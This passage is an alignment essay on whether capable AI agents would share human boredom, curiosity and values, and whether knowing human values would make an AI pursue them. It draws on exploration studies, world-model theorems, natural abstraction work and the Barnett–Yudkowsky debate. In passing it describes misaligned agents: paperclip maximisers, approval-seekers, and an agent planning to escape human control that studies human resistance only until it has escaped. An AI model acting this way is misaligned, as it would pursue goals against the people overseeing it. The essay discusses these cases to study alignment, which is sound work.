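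Rentschler and Roberts also trained agents that counted only the current round's reward, so information had no future value to them. Oddly, these agents explored the slot machines about as well as before. (In the maze, the score dropped from 0.67 to 0.41.) Their choices varied almost at random while they had little evidence and became steadier as evidence built up, which resembles Thompson sampling. An observer might have called these agents curious, though nothing in their training rewarded them for learning something they could use later.

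Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict that every AI will decide what to investigate purely by calculating the value of information. They concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop drives of its own. They still expect such drives to differ from human curiosity, because there are many ways to get a mind to investigate things.

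Research on artificial curiosity gives this some support. An agent that gets extra reward for surprise or novelty may indefinitely watch a television that shows random static, since every frame is new and unpredictable. Engineers call this the noisy TV problem. An agent that gets extra reward for *information gain*, meaning how much it revises its picture of how the world works, loses interest once it has learned that the static is random. Both agents have a drive to find things out, but over time they would behave very differently.

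### What human boredom responds to

If human boredom were simply an approximation of efficient search, it should rise when there is nothing useful left to learn and make people leave an activity only when leaving helps them. Psychologists have tested both predictions.

In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016) had 25 students predict numbers that a virtual machine produced, with more points for closer guesses. In some games the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so the students could improve with practice. In others the numbers were completely random, and in a third kind the screen showed each number before the student had to guess it. The students were most bored when they already knew the answer, less bored when the numbers were random, and least bored when they could learn, which fits the first prediction.

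In a second experiment, 20 students could quit any game at any time and start another. They earned a bonus for points, and the most profitable games were those that revealed the answer, since a student could score perfectly on every turn. Yet nobody played any game for its full hundred turns, and the students stayed longest in the games where there was something to learn. They gave up points to leave a task they had mastered, which an agent that cared only about points would not have done. Geana and colleagues suggest that seeing more games might have helped the students recognise each kind sooner, but they also say people may have a built-in bias towards exploring, which serves them well in the richer world outside the laboratory.

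In their third experiment, forty students played the same gambling game, knowing in advance what they would do afterwards. Those who expected to watch an interesting video found the game more boring than those who expected to count words in an article about mathematical typography, even though the later task had no bearing on which gambles were worth exploring. Students who were more bored also explored more within the game when they had several choices left to make.

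People will also avoid monotony when there is nothing to win. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) gave people two buttons. One always showed the same picture, the other drew from a library of 449, and neither paid anything. Within a few dozen presses, participants were choosing the varied button about 80% of the time. In three experiments described in *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025), bored people sought out new experiences even when they were unpleasant.

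An option is *uncertain* if a person doesn't know what it pays, and *novel* if the person has rarely seen it. The two usually go together, but Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Uncertainty Interact to Regulate the Balance Between Exploration and Exploitation*, separated them by sending 32 people to a series of imaginary casinos. Each new casino had familiar-looking slot machines with new odds, so people could know a machine well by sight and have no idea what it paid. Each visit lasted about twenty choices. As the end of a visit approached, people became less willing to pick uncertain machines, which is consistent with the value-of-information calculation. But they became more attracted to machines they had rarely seen, even though they had hardly any time left to use what they learned.

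In Cockburn and colleagues' model, people choose new things because they overestimate the likely payout, not because they want novelty for its own sake. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this explanation. Its 57 participants moved through a network of images in search of a cash prize. One part of the network was a human version of the noisy television, with fifty images that followed one another at random and no money. Participants who had found only the smallest prize kept returning to this part over four further rounds, with no sign of tapering off. Even some who had found the largest prize went back to it. A model in which novelty is rewarding in itself explained people's choices better than models based on information gain, on surprise, or only on optimism about undiscovered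 prizes.

The models have around thirty adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest treating the models as summaries of the data rather than as theories of the mind. It is also hard to distinguish a desire for novelty from a habit of seeking it that is usually useful elsewhere in an hour-long laboratory experiment. Still, the commenter seems to be partly right, because human boredom does respond to how much there is to learn. But people also seek novelty that is of no use to them. An agent that got better at exploring would have reason to stop doing this, which would make it less like a human explorer.

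People differ a good deal in how easily they get bored. Another commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* objected that many people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, and want a new car mainly for the status. Others pointed to people who have enjoyed Mario Kart thousands of times. Defenders of the essay replied that such lives contain more variety than an outsider sees, and that a devoted player notices small differences between games. Whichever side is right, no human would be content to play one identical level for ever.

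### What a future without boredom would lack

Yudkowsky thinks it would matter enormously if an agent lacked the human feeling of boredom, even if it still explored efficiently. He names boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, as a quality whose loss would take away most of the expected value of the future, and it is one of his main examples in arguing that value is fragile.

Yudkowsky's example is a powerful agent with nearly every human value except the dislike of repetition. It searches for the best possible experience until further searching is no longer worthwhile, then repeats that experience everywhere it can reach for as long as the universe allows. Every instance is wonderful and nobody in that future complains, but Yudkowsky expects most people to see it as a terrible waste. Instrumental boredom didn't prevent this outcome, because it only led the agent to explore as much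 as its goal required.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that desires only tasty cheesecake and can't work out the ideal recipe without trying things. Given a billion galaxies, it might use up one of them on a million years of experiments, never making the same cheesecake twice. Anyone who visited during that time would see a remarkably inventive civilisation, but the agent would then turn the remaining galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake.

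According to the argument, human values combine more like a product than a sum. If the worth of a future were the sum of ten equal parts, losing one would remove a tenth of it, but if the parts were multiplied together, setting any one to zero would leave nothing. The example of the repeated experience is meant to show that variety is one of the factors, because that future is as good as it could be in every other way.

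A determined hedonist can accept this future too. The example also becomes less clear if a trillion different people each live the same marvellous day once. None of them repeats anything, so whether their world is nearly worthless depends on whether variety matters *between* lives as well as within them. Many people would find that world disappointing but wouldn't think it had lost almost all its value.

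The rest of human values also might not survive intact in a future this repetitive. People want to learn, to form friendships that develop, and to make choices that change what happens next. An agent that valued these as much as people do could hardly repeat one moment forever. It could perhaps repeat something longer, such as a whole life that contains growth and discovery, but that future would be considerably better than one repeated thrill. To the extent that human values overlap like this, losing one of them does less damage than the product suggests.

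Getting a value slightly wrong is also different from removing it. Yudkowsky himself supposes that humans and aliens with similar enough tastes for novelty would find each other's civilisations worth visiting, so an AI that got bored somewhat less easily than people need not be a disaster. An error about what counts as new looks more dangerous. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who count a video game level with slightly different pixels as a new game. They could dislike repetition as much as we do and still, to human eyes, do the same thing for ever.

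Finally, the argument concerns an agent with enough control to arrange the future as it likes. It applies much less to a world of many agents with different goals, whose differences might create variety. A later section discusses the separate claim that competition would weed out minds that never get bored. The outlook is bleaker for the paperclip agent than for the agent in the example, because the paperclip agent lacks the other human values too. It might do an immense amount of science before settling on its final method, and then never do any again.

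### Beauty as a second case

People make a similar argument about beauty. Mathematicians use a sense of beauty to decide which ideas to pursue, and music helps groups coordinate and remember things. A capable agent would need to do these things too, so perhaps it would also come to appreciate beauty. Yudkowsky and Soares think their reply about curiosity also applies here, because the human feeling is only one of many ways to do what the agent needs to do.

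Mathematical beauty is probably the most promising part of the case. Every agent that does mathematics faces the same mathematics, just as AlphaZero and human players faced the same chessboard. Short proofs that connect distant ideas help anyone who wants to prove more, so an agent might well learn to look for them. But it would have no reason to prefer an elegant proof if a ten-thousand-page one was quicker to find and served its goal equally well. The usefulness of music depends on facts about human memory and human groups, and what an agent would gain from admiring a sunset is even less clear.

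Training could still leave an AI with tastes of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that likes code to use memory elegantly, because that preference once helped it with another goal and training made the preference permanent. Such an AI would want a kind of beauty for its own sake and might fill a galaxy with it, but few people would enjoy the result.

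## Must a capable agent learn what humans value?

An agent can make paperclips without sharing human values, but it can hardly do so without knowing what its actions lead to. If it also has to predict people, and people act on what they value, then perhaps any capable agent has to learn human values to do its job. That would show only that the agent *represents* those values. Whether the knowledge would also motivate it is the subject of the next section. The first half of the argument, that a capable agent must know what its actions lead to, is a theorem.

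### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must learn a world model if it is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it perceives.

In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ that come close to the true probabilities.

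The simplest goals are to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. These combine into sequences, such as fetching steel and then cutting it, and into alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has *failure rate* $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have. With $\delta = 0.2$, its chance of success is at least 80% of the best possible, even on goals that no agent could achieve often.

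The proof uses bets. Suppose a truck that takes the coast road arrives undamaged with probability $P$. The agent can achieve its goal either by sounding the horn and then sending ten trucks of which *at most* $k$ arrive undamaged, or by flashing the lights and then sending ten of which *more than* $k$ do. The horn and the lights only commit the agent to one side of the bet. An agent that wants to achieve the goal should choose the likelier side, so its first action shows which side that is.

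If $P$ is 0.7, there is a 35% chance that at most six trucks arrive undamaged and a 62% chance that at most seven do. A perfect agent therefore flashes the lights for every $k$ up to six and sounds the horn from seven upwards. Someone could work out from these first actions alone that $P$ is about 7/10. An imperfect agent may switch from lights to horn at a slightly different $k$, but if it switched at a very different one, it would fail more often than $\delta$ allows.

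Each attempt takes two sub-goals (try the road, then get the specified result) and the opening signal takes one more, so a bet on $N$ attempts has depth $2N+1$. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability.

For a perfect agent ($\delta = 0$) and goals of depth 101, which allow 50 attempts, a true probability of 0.5 gives an error of at most about 0.07, so the estimate lies between 0.43 and 0.57. If the true probability is 0.001, the bound is about 0.0045, over four times the probability. An event that rare has a 95% chance of never happening in 50 attempts, so the agent bets that it won't happen. It would make the same bets for any probability from zero to about 0.014.

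Richens and colleagues point out that even a very competent agent may never learn some rare facts. This matters for human values because some of them show mainly in rare situations. A steel supplier might sign a thousand ordinary contracts without ever having to choose between the business and a friend's life.

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate, so even modest success at long plans requires accurate knowledge. An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of depth 1,001 has the same error bound as the perfect agent at depth 101, because $(n-1)(1-\delta)$ is 100 in both cases.

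### Where the guarantee stops

None of this applies to agents that seek only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at every goal that its next action settles without its choices usefully narrowing down the probabilities of the outcomes. The agent only has to know which action is best. If the coast road is safer than the hill road, it takes the coast road, whether the chance of arriving safely that way is 0.9 or 0.6.

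The theorem shows that an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent plans by consulting one. However, the result seems to hold even when its assumptions partly fail. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, yet the average error of the recovered model still shrank with depth at about the rate the bound suggests.

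An agent can know what follows from an action without knowing every cause. Suppose a supplier's prices go up whenever its letters turn curt. In a stable world, an agent can plan well without knowing whether irritation raises the prices or high prices cause the irritation. But if the supplier hires a politer secretary, the agent needs to know which. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes well with a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data.

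Real agents also never see the whole state of the world, and they can't see anyone's values directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents with a partial view and to agents that choose partly at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. However, the goals in this proof are about the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world. In the extreme case, if its sensors always showed the same thing, it would have nothing to learn.

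Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* gives a more positive result for agents that can return to a starting point and try again. If such an agent is optimal on a rich enough class of goals, it must have a model that predicts its *observations*. But a model that predicts everything people visibly do need not separately represent what they want, so the result doesn't show that the agent must learn what humans value.

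*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxed the assumptions further. The agent only has to do well on average over a set of prediction tasks, and it may act partly at random and see only part of its environment. The most important limit here, which Nayebi also states, is that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) makes this limit precise for memory. For example, an agent might negotiate with two suppliers, one who walks out on anybody who haggles and one who walks out on anybody who doesn't. With each, the right approach is worth 40 paperclips more than the wrong one. Nothing in the room shows which supplier the agent is facing, so it has to remember. If the agent always reaches the negotiation and doesn't discount the future, the theorem implies that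 its memory must distinguish the two suppliers whenever its expected loss with each is below 20 paperclips, the expected loss from tossing a coin. If its expected loss is no more than four paperclips with each, its memory states for the two must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap.

Now suppose that only one of the suppliers secretly supports an orphanage. If this never changes which action is best, the agent can do perfectly well without remembering it. The theorem implies that the agent must remember the suppliers' manners, but not that it must remember which one supports the orphanage.

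### From predicting the world to predicting people

These theorems apply to people in the same way as to trucks. In a world that contained a mayor, an agent that was good at *every* goal up to some depth would have to be good at goals such as getting the mayor to sign at least 30 of 50 permits, so it would need to predict the mayor. But the paperclip agent has only one goal, and how much it needs to know about people depends on how much their choices affect the number of paperclips.

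Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that all realistic agents are uneven in this way. They prove that a simple agent, one that is not quite optimal and reacts only to its current state and goal, cannot keep a fixed failure rate on all goals as the depth grows, because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 1% worse than possible on one step does about 63% worse on a goal that repeats the step 100 times. Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They think an agent can succeed with an accurate model of a few critical steps and a completely wrong model of everything that doesn't affect its success.

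An agent can calculate the value of knowing what people care about in the same way as the value of any other information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running the factory on a local holy day would yield 5 extra paperclips, but three suppliers in ten would take offence and withdraw, losing the agent 40. If the agent can't tell which suppliers these are, opening would lose it 7 paperclips on average, so it stays closed and gains nothing. If it can tell, it opens in the other seven cases in ten and gains 3.5 on average. Learning what the holy day means to each supplier is therefore worth 3.5 paperclips per decision.

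If the agent makes its own steel and needs nothing else from the townspeople, it gains 5 paperclips by opening regardless of how they feel, so knowing their feelings doesn't help it. An agent that trades with people has to learn a good deal about their values, while one that can safely ignore them does not. Greater capability could lead an agent to learn more or less about people, because it makes learning about them easier but can also make them matter less to the outcome. An agent that planned to escape human control would need to predict human resistance for a time, but perhaps not afterwards.

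The trading agent's knowledge would also be lopsided. It needs to know what suppliers, customers and regulators will do, so it would study most closely the people who can help or hinder it. The wishes of small children, or of downstream villagers who have no lawyer, affect the number of paperclips much less. It would learn more about which insults lead to a boycott than about which ones people suffer in silence.

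Some moral judgements also depend on knowledge that an agent can lack even if it is competent at these tasks. People often blame someone because things would have gone differently if that person had acted otherwise. Nayebi shows that even a perfect model of what each action tends to lead to is not in general enough to determine whether a different action would have changed the outcome in a particular past case. Suppose a medicine cures half of all patients, and a doctor withholds it from one who then dies. Knowing those odds exactly does not settle whether this patient would have lived. An agent that only plans ahead may have little use for the answer.

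The case that a capable agent must learn what humans value is much stronger for the AI systems that people build today. Developers train these systems to write condolence letters, settle complaints and follow vague instructions, which all require working out what somebody wants. But the systems learn this because of the tasks their developers chose, and one trained only to design alloys could be extremely capable without it.

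### Would any good predictor find the concept of human values?

An agent that has to predict many human reactions would waste memory by storing them one by one. "She wants her children to be safe" covers thousands of cases in a few words. So a good predictor might form something like the human concept of values simply because it saves effort.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed a general version of this idea, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It holds that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. It also holds that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones. A gas is the standard example. Collisions between its molecules quickly erase almost all information about where each one started, but the total energy, the volume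 and the number of molecules remain. Anyone who wants to predict the gas's behavior from outside, human or not, has good reason to track these quantities.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one mind's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two things they can observe, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable has to account for everything the two observations have in common. Alice wants to be sure that her variable $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. She can be sure exactly when $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

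$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

The first condition, *mediation*, means that once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ provides no further information about $X_2$. The second, *redundancy*, means that either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions for two distant parts of the gas. Both parts have the same temperature, so an observer can work it out from either one, and once it is known, observing one part provides no further information about the other.

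Bob's variable must contain all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Alice's variable is part of that shared information, so Bob's must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's guarantee fails unless she can work out her variable from each of them alone. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the result.

To apply this to a human value, let $X_1$ be how a supplier behaves at work, $X_2$ how the same person behaves at home, and $\Lambda$ the person's honesty. If observing the person for a week in either place revealed how honest they were, and nothing else linked the two behaviors, every good predictor of both would have to contain something equivalent to honesty. But many people are honest about invoices but lie to their spouses, so the redundancy condition holds only loosely at best. The theorem also applies only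 to agents that already make the same predictions about the person. An agent that ignores people makes few predictions about them, so it has nothing to translate.

### Wentworth's estimate and his doubts

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) applied the hypothesis directly to human values. He argues that a perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, in the sense that it would predict everything they did because of them, but nobody could point to the part of the simulation that was their values. The same holds for trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks that learn to predict images often have a simple internal feature for trees, sometimes a single unit that becomes active when a tree is present. Wentworth's explanation is that real networks can't keep track of every molecule, so they have to use summaries, and "tree"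 is a good one.

Human values may have a simple summary even though evolution put them together messily, from whatever helped people's ancestors reproduce. The biology of a tree is messy too, and "tree" is still a useful summary of it. Wentworth suggested that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He put the chance at perhaps 70% that a broad class of systems, including neural networks, would develop a simple internal representation of human values when trained to predict. Much of his doubt was about whether the theory extends from objects to their properties, and some was about whether natural abstraction is the right way to think about the matter at all. He also admitted that nobody knows what kind of thing to look for inside the network, so people might not recognise the representation when they saw it.

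The essay's title refers to a longer path, in which later training would make a system aim at the values it had already represented. Wentworth gave that step a 10–20% chance, and the whole path about 10%. So even Wentworth, who was optimistic about AI representing human values, thought an AI was much more likely to know these values than to adopt them.

Wentworth has since said that the essay blurred two claims. He is at least 85% confident that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions. These inputs are the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He leaves open whether the values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because values differ so much between distant cultures. A mind could therefore share the human concept of a child without having any compact concept of what parents want for children. In his 2025 update to *The Plan*, he still proposes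 searching an AI's internal concepts for a good target once researchers understand abstraction well enough.

A participant in these discussions suggested that most alien civilisations would probably have a concept of a sphere, but hardly any would have a concept of the exact shape of a human body unless they had met humans, in which case they would need one quickly. Human values seem more like the body than the sphere. If so, an AI would have a concept of what humans value if it dealt with people, but not otherwise.

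### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that minds converge on shared concepts in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could plausibly mean. Engineers can graft parts of one neural network onto another, or merge two networks, and the result works.

They also cite a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh's team gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether the two kinds of model grouped the same items together. For instance, they checked whether the pictures that a vision model placed nearest to a picture of a heron corresponded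 to the captions that a language model placed nearest to the heron's caption. The groupings were more alike for better language models. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the team left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Later tests have given mixed support. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate one text model's internal codes into another's without matched examples, which could hardly work if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent similarity in overall structure disappeared, but similarity in which items are close neighbours remained, including between vision and language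 models.

Even if these networks converge strongly, they may be converging on a human view of the world, because nearly all of them learn from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write. AlphaZero is a partial exception, since it learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, but it faced the same rules as human players. This fits another of Nayebi's results, that two agents must divide situations up in equivalent ways if they do almost perfectly on the same tasks and keep no unnecessary distinctions. Their agreement comes from the tasks, so an agent with quite different tasks could divide the world up differently.

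### How well do language models predict moral judgements?

Language models can learn what people value by learning to predict text. To predict the next words of a novel or an advice column, a model has to anticipate what the characters will resent or what the columnist will condemn. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues tested how much OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had learned by having it rate how moral or immoral 464 short scenarios from earlier psychology research were. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

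This is impressive, but when the scenarios range from kindness to cruelty, a model can achieve most of a high correlation just by telling the two apart. Averages also hide disagreement. If half the raters find an act admirable and half find it appalling, the average is the same as if nobody cared. A model could match every average and still fail to predict which acts divide people, or whom it would offend.

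In 2025, Sarah Schröder and colleagues looked for a different weakness by making small changes to the wording of moral scenarios that greatly changed their meaning. People's ratings shifted accordingly, but the ratings from language models, including GPT-4, moved much less. The models seem to have responded partly to how closely a sentence resembled familiar ones, which works well on ordinary scenarios but badly on altered ones. Much stronger models have appeared since and may make fewer of these mistakes.

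The tests are good evidence that a system can learn a lot about human moral judgement from human writing without being given a list of values. They are weaker evidence that *any* capable agent would learn it, because few agents could have more reason to than one that learns from human writing. AlphaZero, for example, became far stronger at chess than any person without learning anything about human moral judgement.

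## Does understanding human values lead an agent to pursue them?

Rob Bensinger, who later worked with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", that a genie could understand a wish perfectly and still act on some other standard. A wish could therefore go wrong even if the genie didn't misunderstand it, lack the power to grant it, or bear a grudge. Bensinger was answering a common objection to the paperclip maximiser, that it is an absurdly stupid kind of superintelligence. People who raise this objection argue that an AI able to outwit humanity would surely grasp that its owners did not want to be turned into paperclips.

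Bensinger assumed that programmers would have to give an AI its goal while it was still too simple to interpret their wishes. They might tell it to adopt human values once it was clever enough to understand them, but they would have to express that instruction as a test the early system could apply, such as whether people report being satisfied. If the test was slightly wrong, the AI would eventually understand exactly how it was wrong but would keep applying it.

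MIRI's researchers often compared an AI that understands human values but doesn't pursue them to people who use contraception. Natural selection favoured people who enjoyed sex because sex led to children. Biologists understand this, and they still use contraception. Learning what shaped their desires did not make them want to have as many descendants as possible.

Humans understand natural selection's "goal" of genetic fitness without adopting it, which shows that understanding a goal is not enough to make an agent pursue it. This is weaker evidence about how often AI training would fail in the same way, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them want it as such. Language models, by contrast, learn a great deal about what people want by predicting text before developers train them to behave in particular ways. This reverses the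 order that Bensinger assumed and is one reason the argument resumed in 2023.

### Does a good judge make a good target?

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) claims that MIRI's researchers had expected two difficulties in building a safe AI. The first, which Barnett calls *value specification*, was producing a function that scores outcomes roughly as people would. The second was getting the AI to maximise that function. Barnett also claims that language models were well on the way to removing the first.

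An AI that merely understands human values does not supply such a function, since it might lie when asked about an outcome, or stay silent. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, stated its moral judgements openly, and Barnett thought them nearly as good as an average person's. If $J(o)$ is the model's verdict on outcome $o$, a programmer could put it where the utility function used to be:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, J(o)$$

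The complexity of value had seemed to rule this out, because nobody could write $J$ by hand. Barnett concluded that this complexity means only that an AI has to *learn* human values. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about $J$, and he agreed that getting an AI to adopt a chosen goal was still an unsolved problem.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all the detail has to get into the AI's *preferences*, where every extra detail is another thing that can go wrong. He compared good predictions to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need them, but better bearings are no reason to expect someone to build the machine soon.

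Bensinger explained the difference by saying that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. A reasoning flaw that makes an AI bad at economics will probably make it bad at chemistry too, but an AI can be excellent at both without caring about human welfare. Suppose developers want an AI to maximise diamonds, but it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds is currently the best way to get more digits, it will make as many diamonds as an AI that wants them for their own sake, so training on the number of diamonds can't distinguish between the two.

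Another participant objected that developers can make reality bite back against whatever they choose. If they penalise an AI for hurting people, it loses reward just as it would for getting a fact wrong. The penalties can also become more precise as the AI learns, so an AI that has learned never to lie can then learn the exceptions. This is a fair reply to the slogan, but it doesn't resolve the diamond example. An AI's beliefs are constantly tested without any effort from developers, but developers have to test its preferences themselves, in situations they can set up and judge, and the two diamond-making AIs behave differently only when diamonds stop being useful for calculating pi.

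Soares had a different worry, that $J$ might be a bad target even for an AI that sincerely pursued it. GPT-4 could correctly answer a question about what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Soares thought this was little evidence that it knew which strange futures are worth creating, and that an AI pushing as hard as possible towards GPT-4's concept of "moral" would not create a good one.

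A more powerful agent can consider more plans, which makes it more likely to find the judge's mistakes even if the judge is equally accurate. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is terrible but mistakenly gets a higher score than any good plan. An agent that considers 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one of these. An agent that considers a million will find about 100 of them, and will choose one because it has the highest score.

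Barnett responded that people make mistakes too, and that if a judge as good as a person isn't good enough, it is hard to see who could specify the target. Soares conceded that sufficiently careful people could specify it indirectly, by pointing the AI at whatever people would want after careful reflection rather than at their present answers. He added that if this works, learning the right values is not especially hard. He roughly estimated that at least 80% of the difficulty lies in aiming an AI at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds.

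### What the two sides still disagree about

Bensinger asked what was new about consulting a language model, since an AI could already consult a person. Others answered that a person is slow and lacks context, whereas a model could be part of the system and follow every step of its reasoning. That is a large practical advantage, but it helps only if the system acts on the advice.

To state the disagreement more precisely, one participant suggested that Yudkowsky's argument implies human values are a small target, which training is unlikely to hit by chance. In the same framing, Barnett's observation implies that a short instruction, "ask the model what is good", now specifies roughly the right target. Barnett agreed this was a reasonable summary of his side.

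But as another participant noted, a good world model makes *every* goal easier to pick out, including the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 20 binary digits to pick out human values from among a system's concepts and 15 to pick out "whatever earns approval", and that each extra digit halves the chance that training settles on a goal. Training is then $2^5 = 32$ times as likely to produce an approval-seeker as an agent with human values. If a better world model reduces the lengths to 12 and 7, human values become much easier to specify, but the approval-seeker is still 32 times as likely. Barnett's observation would be reassuring about what training produces only if human values became easier to pick out *relative to* rival goals.

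Barnett and his critics agreed on more than you would guess from the tone of their exchange. Neither side held that understanding human values is enough to make an AI pursue them. Yudkowsky granted that he had not expected anything like GPT-4, and Bensinger granted that MIRI's use of the term "value specification" had probably been confusing. Much of the remaining disagreement was about what MIRI had meant years earlier, which has no bearing on whether AIs will care about people.

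One participant asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 was *only* predicting what people want. GPT-4 had been trained to be helpful, and in a system that works by producing text, predicting a helpful answer is hard to separate from giving one. Wentworth's contribution suggests that conversation can't settle this, because a perfect physical simulation, like the one in the previous section, could answer every moral question just as GPT-4 does. The answers alone therefore don't show whether a system cares. A later section covers evidence from inside the models and from their behaviour.

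### Can a belief move anyone to act?

Philosophers have long argued over whether knowing what is right can move a person to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the *Humean theory*, named after David Hume, as probably the dominant view. It holds that a belief never motivates anyone without a desire. For example, believing that an antibiotic will cure an infection leads people to take it only if they want to be cured or want something else the cure would bring.

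One argument for the Humean theory is that beliefs and desires have different "directions of fit". If a belief doesn't match the world, it is mistaken and the believer should change it, but someone whose desire doesn't match the world has made no mistake and tries to change the world instead. The formula for expected utility represents beliefs as $P$ and desires as $U$, so describing agents by that formula already assumes a broadly Humean view of them. The formula therefore can't prove that the Humean theory is true of every possible mind.

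Anti-Humeans such as Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon think a moral belief can motivate action by itself or produce the desire needed to act. They point out that people who resist a temptation often explain that they thought giving in was wrong, without mentioning any desire. Humeans reply that people are poor judges of their own motives.

Philosophers separately dispute whether moral judgement and motivation must go together. *Motivational internalists* hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. The philosopher Michael Smith defends this view by pointing out that people's motivation reliably changes when their moral judgements do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic until someone convinces her that abortion is permissible. We would then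 expect her to stop protesting. According to Smith, the best explanation for such changes is that motivation is part of making a moral judgement.

*Externalists* explain the same change by good people's existing desire to do what is right. Once the woman changes her mind about what is right, that desire motivates her to act differently. Smith objects that good people care directly about their friends and about justice, and that caring only about "doing what is right", whatever that turns out to be, would be a kind of fetish. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that someone may first help a friend because it is right and later come to want the friend's good for its own sake.

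The externalist's good person works much like the AI that Soares would build by the indirect method. Both have a standing desire for whatever turns out to be right or wanted, and they use their knowledge to work out what that is. An agent with that desire would change what it pursues as it learned more about human values. But the externalist has to explain where the desire comes from, and an AI can't get it from a normal human upbringing.

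Internalism ties motivation to making a moral judgement, so it does not imply that an agent that only predicts moral judgements will be motivated by them. "The townspeople will call this wrong" is a belief about the townspeople, and even anti-Humeans do not think that beliefs about other people's opinions motivate on their own. The philosopher R. M. Hare described people who use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, like a criminal who, to get a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows his crime was "wrong". An internalist would likewise say that the paperclip agent's indifference shows it has not made a sincere moral judgement, however well it predicts everyone else's.

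Even if the agent did make such a judgement, internalism promises only *some* motivation, which other desires can outweigh.

### People who know and don't care

Externalists often appeal to the *amoralist*, a person who makes moral judgements but feels no pull to act on them, and who is neither confused nor depressed. Most internalists reply that such a person is impossible. Psychopathy looks like a way to test this, because people with the condition show little guilt or empathy.

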